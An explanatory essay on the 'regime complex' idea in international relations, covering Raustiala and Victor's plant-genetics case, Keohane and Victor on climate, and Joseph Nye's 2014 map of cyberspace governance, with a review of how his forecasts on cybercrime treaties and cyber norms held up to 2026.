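# The regime complex idea: from cyberspace to the governance of AI

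## What is a regime complex?

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international institutions that deal with one subject, with none of them in charge of the others. The term comes from international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. Raustiala and Victor introduced it in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to describe the overlapping treaties on who may own plant genes. Other scholars applied it to climate change, refugees and security. Nye (2014) applied it to cyberspace in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, and since about 2020 a growing number of writers have applied it to artificial intelligence.

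### Regimes, and the example of world trade

The standard definition of a "regime" in this literature comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who in 1983 described regimes as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of states and others converge in some area of international affairs. The word does not mean a government here. Principles are shared beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general standards of conduct, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are the accepted ways of making collective decisions.

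World trade has all four elements of a regime. The principle is that freer trade leaves countries better off. The two norms that follow from it are reciprocity and "most favored nation" treatment, under which a concession to one member goes to every member. The rules include ceilings on tariffs. The procedures are rounds of negotiation and a system for settling disputes. States built this regime over eight rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Raustiala and Victor recount that states then created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over all the earlier arrangements.

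Even trade is a less tidy example than it once was, because regional and bilateral deals have multiplied outside the WTO. Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) reprints the well-known "spaghetti bowl" diagram of such deals in the Americas. In the symposium that their essay introduces, Christina Davis argues that these deals weakened support for the WTO's own talks by settling the easier issues elsewhere and leaving fewer parties with a stake in the hard ones.

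### Who owns a plant's genes?

Until the 2000s, most studies of regimes examined one treaty and its organization at a time, as if negotiators had started with no existing rules. Raustiala and Victor argued that this approach no longer suited a world with so many institutions, and they used plant genetic resources to show why.

For most of history anyone could take a seed or a cutting and breed from it. Lawyers later named this arrangement the "common heritage of mankind". Genetic engineering upset it in the 1970s. Firms wanted property rights in the varieties they had bred or engineered, which Raustiala and Victor call "worked" resources. Developing countries, many of them rich in wild plants, came to want control over the "raw" material, and a share of what others earned from it. No single conference ever settled these claims. Governments pursued them through five institutions:

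- The International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV), signed in 1961 and revised in 1978 and 1991, gives plant breeders a limited form of intellectual property.
- The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosted a non-binding Undertaking in 1983 and, some two decades later, a binding treaty.
- The Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR), a network of crop research centers, keeps large "gene banks" of seed samples.
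- The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes each state's sovereignty over its biological resources and calls for a fair sharing of the benefits.
- The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards of protection, with the WTO's dispute system behind them.

Each of these is a regime in Krasner's sense. Together they form a regime complex, which Raustiala and Victor defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The lack of hierarchy is an important part of this definition. The WTO has far more political power than the biodiversity convention, but the two have equal standing in international law, and no court or rule of precedence reliably settles conflicts between them.

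The rules came into conflict in 1983, when developing countries used the FAO to declare all plant genetic resources common heritage, including the bred varieties that UPOV treated as property. Eight industrialized countries entered formal reservations. An annex in 1989 played down the dispute without resolving it. By 1991 the developing countries had concluded that their wild plants might be very valuable, and a second annex affirmed national sovereignty over them, nearly reversing the 1983 position.

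The new sovereign rights caused the most trouble for the gene banks, because they contradicted the banks' policy of open access. CGIAR first tried to separate samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains, and nobody could sensibly divide the credit among countries of origin. After about a decade, the new FAO treaty resolved the problem by creating a common pool for 35 food and 29 feed crops. Those who sell products bred from the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

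States also chose where to negotiate. Developing countries favored the FAO, where they outnumbered developed countries. The United States took intellectual property to the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. Governments sent agriculture officials to the FAO, environment officials to the biodiversity convention, and trade officials to the WTO. As a result, the same governments endorsed benefit-sharing in one forum and strong private rights in another. Some of these contradictions were deliberate. Raustiala and Victor use the term "strategic inconsistency" for writing a rule in one forum to conflict with a rule elsewhere, in the hope of forcing a renegotiation.

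Raustiala and Victor compare TRIPS with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Protocol's negotiators had no earlier rules on those chemicals to work around, so they could agree on precise terms and clear timetables. The TRIPS negotiators did have to work around earlier rules. They required states to protect plant varieties either by patents or by some other "effective" system of their own design, and left the details to a review due in the late 1990s. By the end of 2003 the review had barely begun. Raustiala and Victor expect that where regimes overlap, negotiators will often agree on something broad, governments will try out interpretations in practice, and formal rules will change only when easier fixes have failed.

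They concede that this is one case, and an unusually intricate one. They offer conjectures rather than a finished theory, but those about inconsistency and venue have shaped most of the later work.

### The spectrum from integration to fragmentation

Victor returned to the idea with Robert Keohane, one of the founders of regime theory, in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They described climate governance as "a loosely-coupled set of specific regimes" and asked why it had taken that form. Their main addition was a spectrum that runs from a single institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to scattered institutions with no core and few or no links among them. Nested regimes, in which narrower agreements sit inside a broader one, and regime complexes, whose parts are connected but have no overall design, lie between the two ends.

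An earlier draft by Keohane and Victor (2010) lists the institutions in the middle of that range at the time. The UN climate convention had nearly universal membership, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. There were also clubs of large economies, including the G20, which agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank ran its own climate funds. The Montreal Protocol, written for another purpose, had by some estimates done more than Kyoto to limit warming gases. Because these institutions were only loosely coupled, the World Bank's fund to reduce deforestation could move ahead while UN talks on the same subject stalled. In a tightly integrated system, the stalemate would probably have held up both.

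Three forces are thought to determine where an issue falls on the spectrum: the distribution of interests, the gains from linking issues, and the management of uncertainty. In slides from a lecture at the London School of Economics (LSE, 2010), Keohane says that on climate, interests diverge, uncertainty is pervasive, and linkages are harder to make than in trade.

Whether states create one institution or several depends first on their interests. If the most powerful states all want roughly the same thing across a broad range of issues, they will ask for one institution, and its rivals will not survive. If they want different things, like-minded states form clubs and keep the benefits for members.

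The trade regime held together for so long because governments could link issues. A government can accept foreign competition in one industry in exchange for access to markets in another, and the most-favored-nation norm then spreads the gain to all, so governments benefit from keeping everything in one bargain. Climate policy offers fewer such trades, but Keohane and Victor think the ones it does offer keep the field from breaking up altogether. States that want deep emissions cuts have to compensate reluctant competitors, for instance by letting them sell emission credits into the richer countries' carbon markets, which ties one regime to another.

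Uncertainty gives governments reason to prefer narrow arrangements that they can revise, because they cannot tell how burdensome a commitment will be or whether others will keep theirs. The European Union built its emissions trading system this way, in rounds, adjusting it in each one.

The draft also treats "climate change" as several different problems. Cutting emissions is hard because everyone gains from everyone else's effort and is tempted to do little. Reflecting sunlight away from the earth has the opposite difficulty, since one state might do it alone and the others would need a way to stop it. It is hard to imagine one institution suited to both. History also matters, because Europe and Japan had invested heavily in the Kyoto system, and founders are slow to dismantle an institution that works tolerably. The whole account is based on two cases, climate and trade, so it is safer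 to use it as a list of things to look for in a new field than as a prediction.

### Where the definitions part

As the idea spread, its definition loosened. Alter and Meunier wrote of "nested, partially overlapping, and parallel international regimes that are not hierarchically ordered". Four years later, Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young defined a regime complex more strictly, as a network of three or more regimes that share a subject, overlap in membership, and interact in ways that people recognize as potentially problematic. Orsini returns to this definition in a later chapter on the history of the concept.

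| | Alter and Meunier | Orsini, Morin and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | No regime ranks above the others | No condition |
| Number of regimes | More than one, with no stated minimum | At least three |
| Harmful interaction | Not part of the definition | Necessary, at least as a recognized possibility |

The requirement that a regime complex lack hierarchy has caused the most argument. Orsini and her co-authors dropped it as ambiguous and unnecessary, and replaced it with a requirement of interaction. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, argue for restoring it. In their view, the absence of any agreed way to rank conflicting rules drives the politics of a regime complex. They see no need to require interaction, because overlapping claims to authority will produce it anyway.

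The charge of ambiguity has some merit. The UN Charter has an article that places it above other treaties, and the European Union's top court insists that EU law and human rights obligations can override conflicting international law, but there is no body that everyone accepts as the judge of such claims. International lawyers have rules of thumb for conflicts between treaties. Alter, Meunier and colleagues (2007) point out, in a working-paper version of *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium*, that these rules resolve accidental conflicts but fail when states really disagree about which rule should take priority. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022) instead treat hierarchy as varying from one complex to the next. That approach is probably more useful for a subject with a partial hierarchy, such as cyberspace, where Nye found one fairly orderly regime inside a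 much looser set.

The other two differences affect which cases count as regime complexes. NATO and the European Union's security and defense policy overlap in members and tasks, and Stephanie Hofmann's essay in the 2009 symposium treats their rivalry as a case of regime complexity. As a pair, they would fall one short of the stricter minimum of three. A group of treaties that fit together without friction would meet Alter and Meunier's definition but not the one that requires potential trouble. Alter and Meunier expect overlap to matter little when states agree on both the problem and the remedy, so in practice the two camps study many of the same cases. The difference matters mostly in new fields, where institutions exist but have not yet had time to come into conflict.

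### How states and others use the overlap

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating an institution to get the result one wants. Judith Kelley's study of election monitoring, which Alter and Meunier summarize, gives an example. Because many organizations observe elections, governments could invite the ones they expected to be lenient, then use conflicts between reports to defend a suspect vote. Kelley adds that fewer governments might have admitted observers at all if the UN had become the leading monitor. It is unclear how common forum shopping is, and Davis suspects that real opportunities for it are rarer than scholars suppose.

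Forum shopping can involve a single decision, but a more ambitious version, which Julia Morse and Robert Keohane called contested multilateralism in 2014, challenges the institution itself. In a passage that Alter and Raustiala quote, Morse and Keohane write that states and other actors unhappy with an existing institution "combine threats of exit, voice, and the creation of alternative institutions". They may move to a rival body or build one. Alter and Raustiala's example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded as a counterweight to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The United States tried to undermine the bank, but it pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year.

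The idea of polycentric governance describes similar arrangements in a more hopeful way. It grew out of Vincent and Elinor Ostrom's work on local government and shared resources in the United States, and it refers to many independent centers of decision that adjust to one another. Its defenders value the chance for each center to experiment and learn from the others. Climate policy is again an example. When US federal legislation stalled, California and a group of northeastern states adopted their own emissions limits, and both sets of rules allowed for trading with systems abroad. Betsill (2015) suggests seeing the UN climate convention more as a coordinator of such initiatives than as an authority that tries to govern all of climate policy. A polycentric system can include cities, companies and provinces, while studies of regime complexes usually begin with agreements among states. The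 two literatures now overlap a good deal, however.

### Flexible, or tilted toward the strong

Two assessments of regime complexes have stood since the early papers, and the favorable one is that they adapt. Keohane and Victor argue that a climate regime complex can have advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive regime, because governments can go ahead where they agree and revise what does not work. Their 2010 draft makes this claim conditional on the complex also meeting standards of coherence, effectiveness and accountability, among others. In the published article, they see little reason to expect that the complex then emerging would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees.

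Daniel Drezner argued in the 2009 symposium that complexity favors powerful states. Following many forums at once takes lawyers, experts and delegations, which rich states can afford, and a strong state can threaten to leave any venue that will not meet its demands. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs had made a related argument about international law in 2007. The evidence is mixed. In the same symposium as Drezner, Laurence Helfer showed that developing countries, outmaneuvered at the WTO, turned to the World Health Organization and other bodies for statements on public health, then brought these into the trade talks. They did not win any fundamental relaxation of TRIPS, but they secured more flexibility than American and European patent holders may have wanted.

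## What did Joseph Nye argue about cyberspace in 2014?

Nye argued that cyberspace has a regime complex, with one orderly regime for domain names and technical standards and much looser arrangements for everything else. He thought a single treaty covering all of it could make matters worse. He was disputing a popular account in which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) were fighting over the Internet. The ITU is the UN agency for telecommunications, where governments make the decisions, and ICANN is a US non-profit that manages domain names such as ".com" and ".org". A conference in Dubai in December 2012 did much to make that account persuasive.

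### The Dubai conference

The ITU called the conference to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty that sets general principles for connecting countries' communication networks. Fidler (2013), in *Internet Governance and International Law*, describes how the Internet then spread without a governing treaty, while engineers, companies and non-profits agreed on its standards and addresses. This is multistakeholder governance, in which such groups make rules alongside governments. Many governments came to see it as a cover for American dominance. Before a UN summit in 2003, China proposed an international Internet organization and an Internet treaty, with support from developing countries. In 2005 they got only the Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss issues but has no power to make decisions.

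The revision of the telephone treaty gave these governments another venue. Russia proposed an article under which states would have "equal rights to manage the Internet", including its names and numbers. Hamadoun Touré, the head of the ITU, had said that the conference would leave Internet governance alone and decide by consensus, but neither assurance proved fully correct. The revised treaty does not mention the Internet or include Russia's article. But it does have new articles on network security and bulk unsolicited messages, which the United States feared would give governments an excuse to regulate content. The conference also adopted a non-binding text, Resolution 3, under which all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" in governing the Internet.

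Nye writes that "the vote in Dubai was 89 to 55" against the Western governments, but those figures count signatures. Fidler reports that 89 of the 144 delegations with voting rights signed the treaty and 55 did not. The conference chairman said that some of the 55 only needed to hold consultations before signing (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). The delegates held one formal vote on the treaty's wording, over a clause recognizing states' right of access to telecommunication services. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who follow these negotiations, gives the result as 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions.

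The vote caused alarm. CCIA, a technology industry association, said in *WCIT Vote Threatens Internet* (2012) that the fears of many citizens and businesses had come true. In *The Internet Yalta* (2013), Klimburg compared the Dubai conference to the 1945 meeting where Allied leaders negotiated over postwar Europe, and thought it might open a long Internet Cold War between authoritarian and liberal states. Milton Mueller disagreed within days in the Internet Governance Project's *ITU-phobia* (2012), calling the ITU a weak and declining body with no enforcement powers and no control over the Internet's standards, names or numbers. He thought the United States had kept nearly everything it opposed out of the treaty and then treated the result as a defeat.

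### Snowden, São Paulo and the commission

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency spied on Internet traffic. The disclosures strained the Western side of the supposed war by sharpening a dispute between the United States and Europe over privacy. Third World Network (2014) reports that they also led Brazil to demand a restructuring of Internet governance and to call the NETmundial meeting on the subject, held in São Paulo in April 2014.

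About 800 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and the technical community attended, and others took part from 30 remote hubs. All could contribute to the text on an equal footing. The statement they produced was explicitly non-binding (NETmundial, 2014). Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, reports that Russia, Cuba, India and the civil society groups did not agree to it. Russia complained that the organizers had neglected its proposals for a UN or ITU mechanism, while civil society wanted a stronger condemnation of mass surveillance and a commitment to net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike. Nye thought the disagreement between the two philosophies had seemed "somewhat less stark" than at Dubai. He was more guarded in a newspaper column of the time, *Safeguarding cyberspace*,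 where he wrote that the meeting had only slightly eased worries about a crisis.

His paper came out in May 2014, the month after NETmundial, as the first in a series for the Global Commission on Internet Governance (2016). Two think tanks, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and Chatham House in London, had launched the commission that January out of concern that the Internet was fragmenting. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it. The announcement *The Global Commission on Internet Governance* lists Nye among the commissioners, so he took part in the debate as well as studying it.

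Nye (1937–2025) was a political scientist at Harvard who had spent much of his career on nuclear weapons. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's obituary, he wrote *Power and Interdependence* (1977) with Robert Keohane, coined the term "soft power" for getting what one wants by attraction, and oversaw policy on nuclear proliferation in the Clinton administration. His work with Keohane and his work on nuclear weapons both influenced the 2014 paper.

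### The definition and the map

Nye treats cyberspace as much wider than the Internet, including private networks, mobile phones, undersea cables and satellite links. Its physical layer of cables and machines sits on the territory of states, which can control it, but information moves across borders cheaply and is hard to police. He therefore rejects the widespread description of cyberspace as a global commons like the high seas. He also doubts that users can govern all of it themselves. Elinor Ostrom had shown that communities can manage shared resources without a government, but the conditions she identified are only weakly met in a system that has billions of users and a future nobody understands well.

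Nye defines a regime complex as "a loosely coupled set of regimes", which he takes from Keohane and Victor's work on climate. This definition is looser than the one Raustiala and Victor began with, because it requires neither overlap nor the absence of hierarchy between the parts. On Keohane and Victor's spectrum, he places cyberspace about halfway between a single legal instrument and fragmented arrangements. He says a regime needs "a degree of hierarchical coherence among norms", but he does not apply his definition of a regime complex strictly. He says that no regime exists for espionage, yet he includes espionage in the complex. In practice, he describes a collection of norms and institutions, only some of which are coherent enough to be regimes. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017) sorted the restraints on states into nine types, by how formal they are and how many states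 they cover, and again called the whole a regime complex.

The paper's best-known feature is a map, an oval containing some twenty groups of institutions and activities. The ITU and ICANN each have a place on it, among many others:

- the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict
- the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime from the Council of Europe, together with the police organization Interpol
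- the World Trade Organization
- the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand
- civil rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation
- computer emergency response teams, which warn one another of attacks and help to contain them
- decisions by Internet service providers about how to route traffic
- independent commissions, including Bildt's own

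Nye calls the labels "often arbitrary" and the map deliberately incomplete. He wanted the map to correct the habit of seeing only two options, the UN and the multistakeholder model. Domain names and technical standards are a small part of the subject, and ICANN has little to do with security, human rights or development. He quotes Laura DeNardis, a scholar of Internet governance, who thought people should ask which form of governance works best in each context. She thought it made no sense to ask whether the UN or some other organization should control the Internet.

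The two camps at Dubai also look less unified when all these issues are considered. Nye points out that several of the states opposing the West were not authoritarian. Some were developing countries worried about sovereignty or their telecom companies' revenues. The ITU's list of signatories supports this, since it includes Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea as well as China, Russia and Iran. India did not sign, nor did the United States or Japan.

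Many of the institutions on the map, such as the World Trade Organization, have their power and purpose in other fields and affect cyberspace only incidentally. Nye says that states and others play these institutions against one another, a process that Morse and Keohane call contested multilateralism. But he does not follow any one contest in detail, so the map is better evidence of how many institutions there are than of how they interact.

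### Seven issues on four measures

Nye then compares seven issues by the state of their norms. Depth is the coherence of the rules, meaning whether an overarching set exists whose parts support one another. Breadth is the number of states and others that have accepted the rules, whether or not they obey them. Fabric is the mix of states and private actors: a "tight" fabric means that states control the issue, and a "loose" one that companies, engineers or other private groups play the main part. Compliance is how widely people follow the rules in practice. His scores are these:

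| Issue | Fabric | Depth | Breadth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | Loose | High | High | High |
| Crime | Mixed | High | Medium | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Tight | Medium | Low | Low |
| Espionage | Mixed | Low | Low | Low |
| Privacy | Mixed | Medium | Low | Mixed |
| Content control | Loose | Low | Low | Low |
| Human rights | Loose | Medium | Medium | Low |

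Nye calls the top row the core regime. The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numeric addresses of machines. It depends on one authoritative list, the root zone file, which holds the names and addresses of all the top-level domains, such as ".com" or China's ".cn". In 2014 ICANN coordinated these names and numbers under contract to the US Commerce Department, and governments could give their views in its procedures but could not vote. Technical standards come mainly from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body whose members avoid voting and work by what they call "rough consensus and running code". Companies then decide which standards to build into their products.

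States complained about the American role, but Nye observes that none had found it would gain by ceasing to comply. He reasons that everyone has a strong interest in being connected to everyone else, and that the early Internet grew up on standards set in the United States, which later users had little reason to abandon. In March 2014 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that it would give up its role in running the system. It ruled out any plan that would replace it with governments or an intergovernmental organization. Some experts worried that authoritarian states would exploit the change to censor opponents' addresses. Nye thought this would be technically difficult and against those states' interest in a connected Internet. ICANN (2016) records that its contract with NTIA ended on 1 October 2016.

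Nye thought crime was the next most likely issue to develop a regime, since spammers and thieves impose costs on nearly everyone. The Budapest Convention already provided a coherent set of rules, and 42 states had ratified it, but its European origin limited its spread. Russia, China and many former colonies regarded its obligations as intrusions on their sovereignty, and some developing countries expected enforcement to cost a lot and bring little benefit. Some companies preferred to hide their losses rather than damage their reputations. Nye adds that governments may not think the problem is large enough to act on, because even $400 billion a year, the top of the range of estimates he cites, is only 0.05 percent of the world economy. That percentage is ten times too low. World output was roughly $75 trillion at the time, so the share would have been about 0.5 percent, which is harder to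 dismiss. To get around disagreements over what counts as a crime, he suggests following extradition law, under which states cooperate only on acts that are illegal in both countries.

The law of war is old and general, and states control the issue tightly because they are the ones who wage war. In July 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed in principle that this law applies in cyberspace, but few agreed on what it meant in practice. Legal scholars from NATO countries had written a guide, the *Tallinn Manual*, but its origin limited its acceptance elsewhere. Conduct had been uneven. The Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and floods of junk traffic accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. But according to press reports, the United States decided against cyberattacks in Iraq and Libya because it could not be sure of sparing civilians.

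The remaining issues have weaker norms. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited espionage by expelling each other's diplomats. Cyber espionage was too easy and too safe for a similar custom to have formed, and the controversy over Snowden overshadowed an American attempt to single out commercial spying as illegitimate. States' positions on content are hard to reconcile. For example, the US government could not block an email to China from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there, without violating the US Constitution. States do share a text on human rights, the Universal Declaration, but they interpret it differently. Privacy is poorly defined, and the law on it differs greatly between Europe and the United States.

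Nye's scores do not always match his prose. He describes compliance with the law of war as "mixed" but scores it low. He writes that the norms on privacy and human rights lack depth, breadth or compliance, yet he scores both as medium for depth and human rights as medium for breadth. He calls the fabric of crime and espionage loose but enters both as mixed in the table. Five of the seven rows therefore contain some discrepancy. He gives no thresholds for high, medium or low, and he gives a count for breadth only for crime, so the table is best read as one well-informed author's judgment. The gap between the top row and the others would probably remain under any reasonable rescoring, but finer differences, such as those between privacy and war, might not.

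### The case for leaving it loose

Nye thought a single regime for such different subjects was unlikely, for the reasons Keohane and Victor had given for climate. He also thought that trying to create one could be "counterproductive", and he gave three arguments for keeping the links loose.

Loose links let states cooperate on one issue while they fight over another. China and the United States could trade over the Internet while disagreeing about censorship, and countries could pursue criminals together while spying on each other. The Dubai conference supports this argument better than the examples Nye chose. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* explains that the revised treaty also dealt with the cost of using a mobile phone abroad, electronic waste and access for people with disabilities. None of these was the reason the United States gave for refusing to sign. But they were in the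 same treaty as the disputed clauses, so they also lost the support of 55 states because of the quarrel over the Internet. Countries that did not accept the new treaty remained bound by the 1988 version, so an attempt to update one set of rules for everyone resulted in two sets.

Nye's second argument is that "what regime complexes lack in coherence, they make up in flexibility and adaptability". Adaptability matters in a field that had grown from a million users in 1992 to nearly three billion. He takes the point from Keohane and Victor and offers little evidence for it from cyberspace. His introduction counts against it a little, because he says there that technology had far outstripped the ability of institutions to respond over the previous 15 years, when those institutions were already as loosely connected as he wanted them to be. A single treaty might well have been slower still, but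 he does not show this.

Finally, Nye argues that small groups of like-minded states can develop a norm and extend it to others later. His main example is world trade. The United States, Europe and Japan ran the early trade talks largely as a club, and their rules later covered most of the world, including China. The cyber examples are less encouraging. The Budapest Convention and the *Tallinn Manual* also began in clubs, but both met resistance because outsiders had not helped write them. Nye acknowledges this in each case but does not discuss what it means for his general argument. He also does not address Drezner's objection, raised five years earlier, that having many forums favors the states rich enough to attend them all.

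Nye allowed one exception to his preference for loose arrangements. Interference with domain names and standards could break up the working of the Internet itself, so "it might make sense to consider a special treaty limited to that area". He credits the idea to a 2010 paper by Abraham Sofaer, David Clark and Whitfield Diffie, and does not say what the treaty should contain. The exception fits the rest of his reasoning, because a binding agreement is less likely to spread a quarrel in an area where nearly everyone already complies, and more useful where a breakdown would hurt them all.

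### Does order need a dominant power?

Some pessimists in 2014 expected the Internet to fragment because American control over it was declining. They drew on a realist theory of regimes, in which the most powerful state creates and maintains international order because it gains the most from it, and the order decays as that state weakens. Nye preferred two other theories, though he regarded all three as complementary.

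Liberal institutionalism, which grew out of Nye's work with Keohane, holds that states maintain institutions out of self-interest, because institutions provide information, make agreements easier to reach, and help to detect and punish cheating. On this view, a regime exists for domain names because all states gain from one, and none exists for espionage because their interests conflict. Constructivist or cognitive theories deal with how states come to understand their interests. Nye thought this especially important for a new technology. He compared the state of learning about cyberspace with that about nuclear weapons in about 1960, three years before the first arms control treaty took effect. Groups of experts with a shared outlook, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, can influence what states learn.

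Nye disputed the realist forecast partly because different measures of power gave different results. By 2014 China had twice as many Internet users as the United States, and domain names were appearing in Chinese, Arabic and Cyrillic. But eight of the ten largest information companies were American, and Americans made up a disproportionate share of the engineers who wrote the standards. Nye also suggested that loosening US control of ICANN might strengthen an institution built on American philosophy.

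Nye drew the rest of his argument from history. In trade, American predominance faded after Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War, and again as China rose, but the general framework lasted. China even found it worthwhile to obey rulings against itself. In the nuclear field, the American monopoly ended in 1949. A series of arrangements followed, including an inspection agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a group of supplier countries that agreed to restrain their exports. Experts in the 1960s had expected 25 nuclear powers, but there were nine in 2014.

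These cases show that a regime can survive the end of a monopoly. They are weaker evidence that it can work without a leading power, because the United States remained the strongest state throughout and, by Nye's account, started or backed most of the changes. Nye claims only the first point, concluding that states can develop norms to govern a new technology even after a monopoly over it erodes.

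### What he predicted

Nye found recent evidence for both hope and worry. The UN experts had reached agreement after earlier failures, more states had joined the Budapest Convention, and 41 states had agreed to use an existing export control arrangement to stop sales of spyware to authoritarian governments. The United States and China had also set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. The worrying evidence was a general loss of trust, which some dated to the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and others to Snowden's revelation that the National Security Agency had weakened encryption standards.

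He began his conclusion by calling it impossible to predict the future of these norms, because the technology, the interests at stake and people's understanding of them were all changing. He then made the following forecasts:

- A single overarching regime for cyberspace is unlikely "any time soon".
- A good deal of fragmentation is likely to persist. The present regime complex, halfway between one coherent legal structure and complete fragmentation, is likelier to evolve than to give way to either.
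- Different issues will probably develop at different rates, and some will advance while others regress in depth, breadth and compliance.
- Crime seems "ripe for interstate agreement", even if states agree only to help one another with legal and forensic work.
- Privacy may see compromises in the course of trade negotiations.
- War may not be open to formal arms control, but states may develop declared policies, confidence-building measures and "rough rules of the road".
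- Like-minded states may act together to avoid destabilizing behavior, and later try to extend their practice to others by means that range from formal negotiation to development assistance.

Nye calls only the first of these projections clear. He hedges his forecasts about particular issues with "seem" and "may", and the closest he comes to a date is "any time soon". The forecast about crime is still fairly easy to check, because it concerns whether states conclude a wider agreement. The forecast of uneven development would be hard to prove wrong, because seven issues were never likely to develop at the same pace.

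## How well has Nye's account of cyberspace held up?

By December 2026 most of Nye's forecasts had come true, at least in outline. Cyberspace still has no single regime. States have written a wider agreement on crime, but they have produced only voluntary norms and a permanent forum on war, not a treaty. The system for domain names and standards has continued after the American contract behind it ended. Nye's forecast about privacy was less accurate, and he gave little hint of how firmly governments would keep control of the new institutions.

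### Crime: a second treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted a Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, ten years after Nye called the subject ripe for agreement. He thought states might go no further than helping one another with legal and forensic work. The convention provides for that help, especially in sharing electronic evidence, but it also requires members to criminalize certain acts.

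Russia proposed the UN cybercrime convention, and its first proposals worried civil society groups and large technology companies, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The final text was narrower than Russia had wanted. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026) reports that it deals with hacking and fraud, and that Russia plans to ratify it with reservations.

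Support for the convention is broad. The Global Initiative, a research network on organized crime, counted 72 signatories after the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and Propp gives 96 in December 2026. They include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, as well as Britain, France and Australia. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and India signing between June and September 2026. The United States has not signed. This range matters because Nye had partly blamed the limited spread of the older Budapest Convention on its European origins.

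Ratification has gone much more slowly. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The Global Initiative expected that it would not take long to reach 40, but a year later only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database lists reservations by all three, which reject the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also exempts itself from three articles that it considers contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation, and Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same.

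Members have not agreed on how to run the convention either. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed to settle the rules of procedure at a meeting in January 2026, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups. Some governments already want a protocol that would add new offenses. China's draft covers online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's covers extremism, public disorder and "offenses involving historical content", with a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds to it. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

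These drafts are a problem for one of Nye's main arguments, that loose coupling would let states cooperate on crime while disagreeing about content. A treaty on crime has to define what counts as a crime, so governments that want to control content can try to do so through its definitions. They mostly failed in the convention itself, but they can try again in the protocol.

The Budapest Convention has grown faster than Nye's account of its weaknesses would suggest. It had 42 parties when he wrote. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 in June 2026, with 13 more states invited to join. All 14 recent accessions it lists are by states outside Europe, seven of them African. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, parties, signatories and invited states together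 make up half the UN's membership. A newer protocol on electronic evidence, open for signature since May 2022, has 48 signatories but only four parties.

Many states seem to see no need to choose between the two treaties. Ecuador, Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda have all joined the Budapest Convention since 2024 and have also signed the UN convention. Cybercrime therefore looks like a small regime complex, with two treaties that overlap in subject and members and no agreed ranking between them. Nye was right that states would agree, but twelve years later the wider UN treaty is not yet in force.

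### War: norms and a permanent forum

Nye expected states to deal with war in cyberspace through declared policies, confidence-building measures and rough rules of conduct, and he doubted that formal arms control would work. States have acted much as he expected.

Russia proposed a UN treaty against information weapons in the late 1990s. The United States saw it as an attempt to limit American capabilities, and the two countries settled on a group of government experts, which first met in 2004. Nye's 2017 paper describes the group's July 2015 report, which proposed that states refrain from attacking certain civilian targets in peacetime, leave one another's emergency response teams alone, and help with forensic work after an attack. The leaders of the G20 endorsed the report, which Nye thought a rare success for a UN expert group. In December 2015 the General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary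 norms.

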